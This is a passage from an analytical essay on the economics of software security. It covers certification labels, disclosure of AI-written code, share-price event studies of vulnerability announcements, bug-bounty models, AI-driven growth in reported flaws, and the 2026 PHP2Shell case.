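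Governments have applied the same idea to connected devices such as cameras and routers. Singapore introduced a label with four levels in 2020. The lower two relied on the maker's own declaration, and the upper two required tests by an outside laboratory. A careless maker can sign a declaration as easily as a careful one, unless it fears punishment for lying, so only the upper levels come close to passing the signalling test. The American Cyber Trust Mark, which the Federal Communications Commission approved in 2024, is voluntary and has no levels. A shopper can use it to rule out products below the standard but not to choose between two that meet it. Edelman cites theoretical work showing that private certifiers generally prefer a pass mark like this to revealing more.

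Neither label covers business software like the clinic's booking system.

### Saying that AI wrote the code

A seller could also tell buyers how much of a product is AI-written. Hanson (2025), in *Future of Code with Generative AI*, lists customer trust and future regulation among the reasons to do so. The reasons not to include trade secrets and the risk of greater liability if the code is flawed. Hanson does not measure how buyers react, and weighing these reasons is a matter of judgement.

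Most existing disclosure of AI-written code consists of credits in comments and change records, which researchers use to find such code. These credits are easy to remove, and buyers of commercial software normally don't see them. SOC 2 reports may eventually help a little, since KPMG expects forthcoming changes to the criteria to cover AI.

Voluntary disclosure is a weak signal. If buyers distrust AI-written code, an honest seller who admits to using it loses sales that a dishonest seller can keep by saying nothing. Sellers can also easily make the false claim that people wrote the code, and buyers have no reliable way to check it.

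Even truthful disclosure that AI wrote a program would reveal little about its quality, since Mao and colleagues found almost equal densities of high-risk alerts in human-written and AI-written code. A buyer would learn more from knowing whether anyone had reviewed the code. Suppose, as before, that 90% of reviewed programs and 10% of unreviewed ones are sound. If sellers review 90% of human-written programs and 80% of AI-written ones, then 82% of human-written programs and 74% of AI-written ones are sound. The chance that a program is sound therefore differs by 8 percentage points between human-written and AI-written programs, but by 80 between reviewed and unreviewed ones.

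A statement such as "a named engineer approved every change" would be more useful to buyers than a label saying that AI was used, particularly if the seller had to show records of the approvals. After a flaw appears, investigators can still use records of AI use to find other code from the same tool.

### Do developers choose safer coding tools?

Buyers should find it easier to choose on quality in the market for coding assistants than in most software markets. They are programmers, they use the product every day, and Veracode publishes security scores for the underlying models. If they can't select for security, a dental clinic choosing a booking system is unlikely to be able to.

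A team that switched from a typical model in Veracode's July 2026 ranking to the top-ranked one would cut its failures on security-relevant tasks by a third, from about 48 in 100 to 32, before any review.

Veracode's average can't show whether customers are switching to safer models, because it weights every model equally, no matter how many people use it. If half of all developers used the model with the highest pass rate and half used models with a 52% pass rate, the average weighted by users would be 60%, even if no model had improved.

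Developers have many reasons besides security to choose the models at the top of a security ranking, so a rise in the leader's market share would not show that buyers were responding to the scores. Customers who cared only about speed and working code might end up with safer code by accident. A proper test would compare two assistants with similar prices and programming ability but different security scores, and track whether customers moved towards the safer one after the scores were published.

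The flat security scores are more informative about what developers of AI models have been working on. Over the same year, the models became much better at programming, which customers notice within minutes. We would expect this pattern if customers reward working code but rarely secure code. Security may also be harder to train for.

Giving buyers better information when they choose might help. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, an accuracy label led people to choose better AI systems. An assistant's menu could similarly show a security score beside each model's name, although a vendor has little reason to display one unless its own models score well.

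A vendor with unusually safe models could offer a warranty on the code those models write, which would cost it less than it would cost a rival. Klotz notes that vendors of these tools have so far disclaimed responsibility instead.

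## What a seller loses once a flaw becomes public

Buyers who cannot tell safe software from risky software before they pay can still punish the seller once a flaw becomes public. The size of that punishment is *L* in the earlier condition for prevention, *f* × *d* × *L* > *C*. Software companies rarely publish how much revenue a particular flaw cost them, so economists have mostly studied share prices, which reflect what investors expect a company to earn in future.

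### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price departs from its expected path around an announcement. The researcher first works out how the share normally moves with the market, using a period that ends before the news. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, used 160 trading days ending 16 days before each announcement. Those days give two numbers for each share: its average daily drift, *a*, and the amount *b* by which it tends to move when the market moves by 1%. If the share's return on the day of the news is *R* and the market's is *M*, then

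abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *b* × *M*).

Suppose a vendor's share falls 1.5% on the day a newspaper reports a flaw, while the market falls 0.5%. If *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2, we would expect a fall of 0.6% without the report, so the abnormal return is −0.9%.

One such figure means little, because shares move every day for many reasons. Telang and Wattal's results imply that a typical share in their data moved about 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the market. Averaging over 146 announcements reduces the uncertainty to about 3%/√146, or 0.25 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an average fall of 0.6%. The researcher also has to choose a window, the days over which to add up abnormal returns. A longer window catches slow reactions but adds noise. Over 11 days, the uncertainty grows to about 0.8 points, which is too large to detect a fall of 0.6%.

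An event study measures only how a share price responds to the unexpected part of the news. If investors already expect a vendor's products to have many flaws, its share price is low before anyone reports a particular flaw and may hardly move afterwards. The method also cannot separate the reasons for a fall, such as repair costs or lost customers, and it cannot be used for companies without traded shares.

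### What vendors lost

Telang and Wattal's 146 announcements concerned 18 listed vendors between January 1999 and May 2004, and came from newspapers, news wires, the technology site news.com and CERT, a centre that publishes security warnings. On the day of the announcement, the vendor's shares fell an average of 0.63% relative to expectations, a loss of about $860 million. Shares did worse than expected in 64% of cases, so the average was not the result of a few very large losses.

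| Type of announcement | Share of sample | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flaw | 81% | −0.76% |
| Less severe flaw | 19% | −0.04% |
| No patch available | 24% | −1.49% |
| Patch available | 76% | −0.37% |
| Attacker could gain access or steal data | 76% | −0.78% |
| Attacker could only disrupt service | 24% | −0.23% |

(The paper's own tables reverse the two shares for patches, but only the figures above, which match its discussion, fit the overall average.)

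The differences mostly remained when Telang and Wattal considered all the characteristics together. Vendors that had no patch for the flaw, for example, lost a further 0.83 percentage points. Investors did not treat vendors significantly better when the vendors announced a flaw themselves than when an outsider did. Telang and Wattal suggest that a vendor may therefore do better to keep quiet and include the repair in a general update.

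The cost of repairs can't explain a loss of $860 million. Telang and Wattal cite an estimate that fixing a security flaw costs $2,000 to $9,000 during testing and at least four to eight times as much after release. Investors either expected the vendor to lose a great many sales, took the flaw as a sign of wider problems, or overreacted.

More recent data show a smaller loss. Ottonello and Rizzo (2024), in *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?*, examined flaws in the products of 66 software companies between 2006 and 2023. The flaws had severity scores of at least 7 out of 10 and came from the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used and from the Zero Day Initiative, which publishes advisories about new flaws. Over the three days around publication, the vendor's shares fell by 0.22% to 0.28% compared with those of unaffected software companies, depending on the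 method used to calculate the expected return. Ottonello and Rizzo found no significant effect on the vendor's returns over the following quarter.

Telang and Wattal found the smallest losses in the last year of their data, and suggested that investors may have become used to flaws. But the two samples also differ in press coverage. Many of the older announcements were reported in newspapers, whereas a flaw can enter Ottonello and Rizzo's data without any coverage. Microsoft accounts for 46% of the older announcements and about 40% of the newer flaws, so neither average is a good guide to losses at a typical small vendor.

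Telang and Wattal's estimate may also be less certain than it looks. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, studied 167 incidents, such as data breaches, at 73 listed North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Shares fell by 0.7% to 0.9% on average, much as in earlier research, and by 1.3% after data breaches. The average fall across all incidents was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for two facts: similar companies' shares tend to move together, and such news makes prices swing more. Telang and Wattal's main test allows for the shared movement but not for the larger swings. However, their count of rises and falls does not depend on the size of the swings, so they are probably right that vendors lose something.

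### Why customers' shares fell later

Ottonello and Rizzo also used a database of supplier relationships to track the vendors' publicly traded customers. In the three days around a flaw's publication, customers' shares did not move measurably. Over the next quarter, they fell by 0.6% to 0.8%. When attackers used such a flaw against a customer, that customer's shares fell by 1.08% to 1.28% within three days.

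Ottonello and Rizzo think investors are slow to react to a flaw's effect on customers because they overlook who uses which software. Investors do not need to know this to see that a flaw is bad for the company that made the product, or that an attack is bad for its victim, and in both cases the price moved at once. Ottonello and Rizzo reject the idea that the flaws were harmless to customers, since exposed customers later suffered more attacks, invested less and grew more slowly.

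The slow start may have another explanation, based on a rough calculation from the paper's figures. Exposure to a flaw added about 0.7 attacks per 100 customers in the following quarter. If each attack takes 1.2% off a victim's value, the average exposed customer should lose about 0.01%. The three-day test could not have detected so small a change. Investors might therefore have reacted the same way even if they had known exactly which companies used the software.

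The later fall is harder to explain because it is 70 to 90 times larger than the expected cost of attacks. Customers also pay to install patches and may lose business to disruption, but these costs would have to be very large to account for the rest. Part of the fall may be unrelated to the flaw. Ottonello and Rizzo count every customer of the vendor as exposed, whether or not it uses the faulty product, and 742 companies count as Microsoft customers. Their comparison controls for lasting differences between companies, but companies that depend on large vendors may have had worse quarters for other reasons.

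In a forthcoming paper quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk* (2026), Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun find that a company's exposure to cyber risk affects its share returns, its profits and the price of options on its shares. Customers' share prices may therefore reflect some of the danger of relying on flawed software before anyone publishes a flaw.

A vendor is affected more by what its customers do than by their share prices. In the quarter after a flaw became public, exposed companies were more likely to hire a cybersecurity firm for the first time. Hiring one protects the customer but costs the vendor nothing, and Ottonello and Rizzo did not measure whether customers changed vendors. Telang and Wattal mention one case in which customers apparently did. In late 2004 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Internet Explorer's many flaws were causing Microsoft to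 lose users to the browser Firefox, which nearly eight million people had downloaded in about two months. But Firefox was free and took minutes to install, whereas most business software is expensive to replace.

### What a quarter of one per cent is worth

A 0.25% fall in value costs a $10 billion vendor $25 million. Preventing almost any single flaw costs far less, but the vendor does not know in advance which flaws will become severe and public. Suppose one hidden flaw in 1,000 does, and each such flaw costs the vendor 0.25% of its value.

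| Value of vendor | Loss per severe public flaw | Worth spending to prevent one hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $250,000 | $250 |
| $10 billion | $25 million | $25,000 |
| $1 trillion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 million |

If prevention costs $1,000 per flaw, as in the earlier example, only the two larger vendors should pay for it. The incentive depends on the vendor's size because the loss is a percentage of the company's value, while the cost of checking a line of code is about the same for every vendor. The chance of one in 1,000 is only an assumption, and at one in 100,000, the $10 billion vendor should spend no more than $250 per flaw.

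Managers may not feel even this much pressure. If the $10 billion vendor's shares move by 1% on an ordinary day, its value changes by $100 million, four times the loss from the flaw. A manager looking at the share price could not see the effect. Researchers can detect it only by averaging over hundreds of announcements.

The loss may not last, either. Ottonello and Rizzo's data include 332 flaws in Microsoft's products. If each had permanently cut the company's value by 0.25%, together they would have removed more than half of it. Some flaws became public on the same day, so the total would be lower, but still very large. More likely, investors expect Microsoft to have a certain number of flaws. Its shares then rise slightly when no flaw appears and fall slightly when one does, and they end a normal year about where they would have been without these movements. If so, a vendor gains by having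 fewer flaws than investors expect, but an event study can't measure how much.

### Are small losses the right size?

Most flaws never lead to an attack, so it may be rational for investors to ignore them. Some evidence supports this. Ottonello and Rizzo found that flaws with a severity score below 7 did not lead to more attacks on customers, and Telang and Wattal found almost no loss for vendors after less severe flaws. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Romanosky of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, in which the median cost was $170,000, about as much as a typical company spends on IT security in a year. Modest spending on protection may therefore be sensible. However, a few extremely expensive incidents raised the average cost to $6 million.

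This argument covers only the companies' own risk, but much of the harm from a security hole falls on others. Telang and Wattal model a vendor's cost from a published flaw as the cost of the patch plus λ times the users' losses, where λ is the share of those losses the vendor bears through lost sales, damaged reputation or, if the law changes, liability. If λ is well below one, the vendor's share price will fall too little to prompt proper care, even if investors judge the vendor's cost perfectly.

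Ottonello and Rizzo's figures give a rough idea of λ. They link each vendor to an average of 58 listed customers, and the average company in their customer sample is worth $18.6 billion. If each customer loses only the 0.01% of its value that attacks would explain, the 58 customers together lose about $100 million, four times what the $10 billion vendor loses. If each loses the full 0.7% that Ottonello and Rizzo measured over a quarter, together they lose about $7.5 billion, 300 times the vendor's loss. Neither total includes losses to unlisted customers or to the people whose data attackers steal.

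A published flaw can also be evidence of flaws that nobody has found yet. If 90% of reviewed programs and 10% of unreviewed ones are sound, as before, and half of all sellers review their code, a buyer who learns that a program is flawed should raise the probability that its seller skipped the review from 50% to 90%, and should be warier of everything else the seller makes. The inference is much weaker for a large vendor, because a program with millions of lines almost certainly contains flaws however carefully people review it. Telang and Wattal add that popular software attracts more people looking for flaws, so a long list of known flaws may reflect success. A public flaw is therefore most informative about small sellers, few of which have publicly traded shares that could lose value.

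### Customers of AI-built apps

No study has yet measured these losses separately for AI-written products. Telang and Wattal's data end in 2004 and Ottonello and Rizzo's in 2023, and neither study identifies who or what wrote the faulty code. The makers of most AI-built apps have no publicly traded shares, so share prices could not show their losses. An app that earns $500 a month, and that its maker expects to run for another year, can lose at most $6,000 in sales, however many people's records it leaks.

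The best-documented example is Lovable, a Stockholm company whose platform builds apps from written instructions. In 2025, researchers found that apps built with it lacked the database rules that stop one user from reading another's records. The flaw, numbered CVE-2025-48757, reportedly exposed data from more than 170 projects, according to Glitchwire's *lovable dev fixed a critical bug for new projects*. In February 2026, a researcher reported that one app built on Lovable had exposed about 18,000 users, including students and teachers. Lovable then contacted the app's owner, according to Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* (2026).

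The third flaw, in Lovable's own platform, let people see source code, AI chat histories and customer records from thousands of projects without permission. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the company had closed a report of the problem without passing it on, and the flaw stayed open for 48 days. OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026) notes that Lovable denied there had been a data breach when the flaw became public in April 2026.

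Lovable did not lose enough customers to stop growing. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Lovable's net dollar retention was above 100% in November 2025, after the first flaw. This means that increased spending by some existing customers more than made up for the spending lost when others cut back or left. Investors valued the company at $6.6 billion in December 2025 and at $13.3 billion in August 2026, four months after the third flaw became public.

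The flaws may still have cost Lovable money despite these figures. Net dollar retention can stay high while customers leave. If 100 customers pay $10 each, 30 leave, and the other 70 raise their spending to $15, retention is 105%. Demand for AI coding tools was also growing quickly, and Lovable might have grown faster without the bad publicity. A loss of 0.25%, which Ottonello and Rizzo found for listed vendors, would be about $33 million on a valuation of $13.3 billion, too small to detect in a price that a few investors negotiate every several months. The evidence shows only that any penalty was small beside the company's growth. In The Next Web's view, the market for such tools rewards growth over security.

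Lovable's position also helps explain the mild response. In the first two cases, the people whose data was exposed used apps that others had built with the platform. They were not paying Lovable and may never have heard of it. Its customers were the app makers, who could blame the tool, but many could not have judged whether a rival tool was safer.

Other AI-built apps have leaked more sensitive information with even less sign of a penalty. The security firm Red Access found exposed apps that held conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children, a hospital's summaries of doctor-patient conversations, and recordings of school lessons. Some of the apps disappeared from public view within days after the companies heard about the problem, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Taking an app offline stops the leak, but the hospital would lose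 income only if patients learned that their conversations had been exposed and moved to another hospital.

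## Who looks for flaws, and what cheap AI inspection changes

A seller can lose customers or share value over a flaw only after somebody has found and reported it. The chance of that is *f* in the condition for prevention, *f* × *d* × *L* > *C*. This chance used to be low because finding a serious flaw could take a scarce expert weeks. AI models now do much of the searching, and the number of publicly catalogued flaws more than doubled in 2026. Whether this makes sellers more careful depends on who is searching and what happens to the flaws they find.

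### Who has a reason to look

The maker of a program can search it for flaws most cheaply because it has the source code, and it can repair what it finds. But its programmers may see little reason to search, because a more secure program looks the same to its users. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) tested a small reward on 84 software-engineering students in 14 teams. Some teams earned bonus points when scanners found fewer security issues per line than at the previous stage of the project. The other teams were graded the same way but without the bonus. The rewarded teams' code had significantly fewer security issues per line, and they did not get this result by padding the code. However, the bonus covered only issues that scanners detect, so it gave the teams no extra reason to look for hidden flaws.

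Customers also have a reason to look, but each bears only part of the harm. Suppose a flaw would cost each of 100 customers $5,000 on average, and finding it costs $20,000. Together they stand to lose $500,000, so the search is well worth the cost to the group, but no single customer will spend $20,000 to avoid losing $5,000. Companies that use open-source code have the same problem, even though they can read the code. Attackers don't have this problem, because each attacker keeps whatever they gain.

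### What a bounty buys

A bug bounty gives outsiders a reason to search. The maker offers a reward for each type of flaw, and the first person to report one collects the money. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, modelled this as a race between researchers who report flaws and attackers who exploit them. The vendor sets the bounty, and both groups then decide how hard to search. If searching is equally costly for both, the most profitable bounty for a severe flaw is

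*p* = ½(*B* + *W* − *R*) − *c*(*m* + *h*)(*m* + *h* − 1) / (2*mK*).

Here *B* is the vendor's loss from a break-in, *W* is the attacker's gain from it, and *R* is the value to a researcher of the reputation for finding the flaw. The last term reflects how hard it is to influence the race, and depends on the cost of searching (*c*), the numbers of attackers (*m*) and researchers (*h*), and the chance that the program contains a severe flaw (*K*).

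Suppose a break-in costs the vendor $80,000, an attacker gains $30,000 and the reputation from reporting a flaw is worth $10,000 to a researcher. There are two attackers and two researchers, *K* is one half and *c* is $5,000. The formula gives $50,000 minus $30,000, so the vendor should offer a bounty of $20,000. This lowers the chance that attackers reach a severe flaw first from two-thirds to one-half, and the vendor's expected cost per severe flaw from about $53,300 to $50,000. The saving is small because the vendor now also pays for flaws that researchers would have reported for the reputation alone.

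The formula counts only the vendor's own losses. If the break-in also cost customers $1 million, the vendor's best offer would still be $20,000.

Buyers can't treat a high bounty as a sign of safe software, because the best offer rises with *K*, so a vendor that expects more flaws has a reason to pay more. An unclaimed bounty is better evidence of safety. If a vendor offers $20,000 for a certain type of flaw and nobody collects it for a year, either such flaws are hard to find or few people have looked.

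Bounties also restrict disclosure, because researchers who want the money must report privately and normally wait for a repair before publishing. This keeps the flaw from attackers in the meantime, but Gal-Or and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves customers exposed without their knowledge. A bounty therefore raises *f* but can lower *d*, the chance that buyers hear of the flaw, or delay when they hear of it.

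In the basic version of the model, a vendor with a bounty programme also releases its software earlier, since outsiders will catch some of the flaws that further testing would have caught. Gal-Or and colleagues warn that this effect may disappear if the vendor can't process reports or ship repairs quickly. Early release is not always bad for customers. Gal-Or and colleagues cite a 2006 model by Arora, Caulkins and Telang in which a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

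Some vendors invite only selected researchers. According to the model, a vendor facing ten attackers should invite about five, because inviting more lowers each researcher's chance of winning, and so each searches less hard.

Gal-Or and colleagues did not test their model on data. Sridhar and Ng (2021) studied more than 3,800 programme-months on the bounty platform HackerOne and found that higher bounties attracted few extra reports, which suggests that money matters less than the formula implies.

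### When AI-generated reports flood the programme

AI tools make it easy to report flaws, real or not. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, note that the queue at Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, grew by 334% in three weeks. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Some platforms now require a working demonstration of each flaw, and others limit submissions or take a deposit that they keep if the report is spam.

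These rules burden honest researchers but not attackers, who never use the platform. Oyama and colleagues added this burden to the race model, along with the vendor's cost of processing reports. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. If processing reports costs nothing, the vendor's costs rise by 9% because attackers win more races. Above a certain processing cost, the vendor saves more on processing than it loses to the extra damage. That threshold is higher for vendors that would lose more from a break-in, so they are the most likely to be worse off under strict rules. A platform could easily miss the harm, because each remaining researcher succeeds more often while the group as a whole finds less.

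The figures are illustrative and depend heavily on two assumptions. In the main example, attackers reach most of the severe flaws first. When Oyama and colleagues assumed that attackers reached a smaller share first, stricter rules became worthwhile at a lower processing cost. The model also contains no worthless reports, which are what the rules are meant to stop, so it probably understates their benefit. It is more useful for showing the side effect than for judging whether a particular rule is worthwhile. Some direct evidence of the side effect comes from the security company GitGuardian, which reported that reviewers had closed reports of leaked private keys without payment because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

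### A year of 100,000 flaws

VulnCheck, a firm that tracks flaws and attacks, had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). CVE.ICU's separate count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, and concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people find flaws and which types they find.

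VulnCheck says that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of catalogued flaws, but if that share stays constant while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Google's much smaller count of exploited flaws rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, so its monthly rate grew by about two-thirds rather than doubling. Both counts leave out attacks that nobody has noticed.

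### Finding is faster than fixing

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes a ledger of them. By 2 November its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% of those they checked, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). According to VulnCheck's review, reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers.

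VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a staggering failure. The ledger probably makes the backlog look worse than it is, because Anthropic updates it only occasionally. VulnCheck itself had traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes on the ledger. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed 629 repairs among 5,087 reported flaws, according to newer figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), so about seven in eight still had no confirmed repair.

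Anthropic also said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An "issue" may be much less serious than a vulnerability, so the two totals are not directly comparable. But a company can order its staff to fix flaws in its own code, while open-source maintainers receive reports from a company they don't work for and may have only their spare time to deal with them.

Someone who finds a flaw can put pressure on whoever has to repair it by setting a date for publishing it. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) found that publication leads software vendors to release patches sooner, according to a summary by Gal-Or and colleagues. This is good evidence that exposure changes sellers' behaviour, though it concerns the speed of repair and not the care taken beforehand. Publication also informs attackers, so the best deadline is a compromise. Arora, Telang and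 Xu (2008) used a model to look for a deadline that speeds up patches without making them much worse.

AI has changed that compromise. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's normal disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The company's reason is that different searchers increasingly find the same flaw, so a vendor can no longer expect it to stay private for months. Anthropic will give maintainers 30 more days to deal with serious flaws that are already overdue, then publish those flaws.

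A shorter deadline should work well on a company that has been putting off a repair, but it is less likely to help a volunteer who has forty reports and no time. Anthropic says it will include a suggested patch where possible and agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. These measures may help more than the deadline, at least for small projects.

### Will there be maintainers to do the repairs?

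*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models how the supply of maintainers depends on contact with users. Developers invest in building a package before they know how good it will be, then decide whether to share it. Those who share it earn something from each user who deals with them directly, through reputation, consulting work or paid extras. AI tools make it cheaper to build new software from existing packages, which encourages development. But when an AI agent chooses and installs the packages, the user may never read the documentation, report a bug or learn which packages the program contains, so the maintainer earns less from each user.

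In the model, widespread vibe coding does more harm than good if maintainers have no other income. Fewer developers share packages, average quality falls and users end up worse off. The opposite happens if only professional developers use AI and ordinary users still deal with maintainers directly.

Koren and colleagues cite data showing less contact, which is only the first step of the argument. Activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites whose users had less access to it. The creator of Tailwind, a popular toolkit for designing websites, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people than ever were using the toolkit. None of these figures shows that maintainers are giving up or that flaws last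 longer.

Losing bug reports from users may matter little for security, since most security holes cause no trouble ordinary users would notice. Losing the people who make repairs would matter much more, especially now that AI tools are reporting more flaws for them to fix.

### Can buyers check security for themselves?

If a buyer could run a cheap and thorough AI inspection before signing a contract, security would become a search quality, like a program's features. In the worked example, a tool without false alarms had to catch at least 71% of flawed programs to keep sellers careful. False alarms make the requirement stricter. Suppose buyers pay only 50 for any flagged program. A careful seller then loses 70 whenever the tool wrongly flags its program, so care is worthwhile only if the catch rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 71 percentage points. A tool that wrongly flags 30% of sound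 programs cannot keep sellers careful even if it catches every flawed one. But if AI also cuts the seller's cost of checking from 50 to 20, the gap needs to be only 29 points, and a tool that catches 60% of flawed programs and wrongly flags 30% of sound ones would be accurate enough.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on whether an expert has already reviewed the findings. Anthropic also runs a free service called OSS Scanner, which sends findings to open-source projects without human review. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the scanner's 34 published findings, accepted six as minor flaws and had not yet judged the other nine. Many people had already searched curl for flaws, so it may have had few serious ones left. Unlike curl, a dental clinic buying a booking system has nobody who could sort real findings from false ones.

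Any large program will have real flaws, so buyers need to know roughly how many are left. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, call this number the biggest unknown in the field. Removing one flaw is real progress if a program has six, but pointless if it has 6,000.

A buyer could roughly estimate how many flaws a program has by checking it with two different tools. Suppose one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second tool found half of the flaws the first one did, so it probably finds about half of all the flaws, and the total is about 100. Together the tools have found 70, so about 30 remain undetected. If only two flaws were on both lists, the estimate would be 1,000. The method assumes that the tools search independently. AI models with similar training probably miss many of the same flaws, so the true total is likely to be higher than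 the estimate.

Before AI search became common, different people rarely found the same flaw. Oyama and colleagues cite research by RAND, an American policy institute, that put the chance of someone else finding the same flaw at under 1% within 90 days and about 40% over fourteen years. That would fit with a very large number of flaws. Anthropic now sees different searchers finding the same flaws more often. This could mean that the easier flaws are running out, or only that more people are searching with similar models.

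Most buyers could not run such a test anyway, because they have no source code. Many business programs run on the seller's computers, so the customer doesn't even have a finished copy to examine. A bank might insist on a supervised scan in its contract, but a clinic lacks that bargaining power. The seller could run the scan itself and show the result, but the buyer would have to take it on trust, like any other security report from a seller.

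Attackers can inspect software without permission, and each security patch shows them what was wrong with the previous version. Aitel and Geer expected AI to make this information much easier to exploit. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws mostly to faster attacks on publicly known flaws, and suggest that attackers may already be using AI to compare old and new versions. In July 2026, a VulnCheck researcher still thought that AI had helped people find flaws more than it had helped them attack software, according to Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026). Customers who install updates promptly may benefit from this searching, but those who wait several months could easily be worse off.

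Buyers may also stop paying attention if they receive too many warnings. In the earlier illustration, prevention cost $1,000 per flaw, outsiders reported one flaw in ten and buyers heard about half of those, so prevention was worthwhile only if a publicised flaw cost the seller more than $20,000. If AI search raises the reported share to four in ten, that threshold falls to $5,000. But if buyers then notice only one warning in ten, it rises to $25,000, higher than it was without AI search. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-generated attack code is now common for prominent flaws, which makes it harder for customers to tell which warnings are urgent. If prevention cost $300 per flaw, the $25,000 threshold would fall to $7,500.

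### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs most of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The flaws affected versions from 5.4.0, released in 2012, to 8.5.11, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, says one of the flaws first came to light in 2024, during PHP's first outside security audit in several years. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair. The possible repairs risked breaking existing programs, creating a new weakness or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintained. Nobody knew how to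 take over a server using the flaw, and the few developers who understood that part of the code had other work. Work on the repair stalled and restarted for months.

According to *Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026), AI-assisted research showed in August 2026 how dangerous the flaw was. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (Calif, 2026) credits the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with OpenAI, with finding the two flaws. News of the flaws leaked before the repairs were ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attack attempts began on 17 October, four days before the repairs were released. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they installed the update.

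How much damage followed is unclear. Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly after the release. OffSeq's decoy servers recorded attempts from only nine addresses in the first 48 hours, but decoys can't show how many real servers attackers broke into. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Even if attackers did little damage, the alarm may have been necessary, because the rush to install the update may have prevented more.

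This case bears little resemblance to a market punishing a careless seller. An expert noticed one flaw in 2024, but only a small group knew about it, so PHP's users could not respond. PHP also has no price to cut or paying customers to lose. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and asked the companies that run on PHP to help pay for its security. Many of those companies could have afforded to search the code themselves, but each could leave the job to the others.

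AI-assisted research did settle whether the flaw allowed a takeover. Until then, the maintainers had a reason to put off a disruptive repair. Once researchers showed that it did, the maintainers produced a repair in about two months. Cheap inspection may therefore help with flaws that experts already know about but have not taken seriously, though it did not give PHP more people who could make the repair.

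### What the old flaws imply

Most flaws reported in 2026 are probably in human-written code. The exact share is unknown, because a CVE entry does not record who wrote the faulty line. By March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab had linked only 78 of 46,831 advisories to AI-written code, although it missed many cases. Also, if flaws still take 218 weeks to come to light, as GitHub estimated in 2020, a typical flaw published in October 2026 dates from August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The PHP flaws are about ten years older.

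Markets seem to have been poor at detecting flaws long before AI wrote much code. At the rate to mid-November, 2026 will end with about 115,000 new entries, more than half of which would not have appeared at the previous year's pace. Some of the increase comes from new code, and some entries are trivial, but much of it must be flaws that had existed for years in products whose makers had reputations to protect. Many of those makers also offered bounties or had share prices that dip slightly when a flaw becomes public. PHP's flaws lasted for more than a decade even though its code was open to everyone.

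A more charitable explanation is that, if attackers exploit only about 1.4% of known flaws, it may have been sensible to leave many of the others alone when an expert had to search for each one by hand. That argument is weaker now that both searching and attacking are cheaper.

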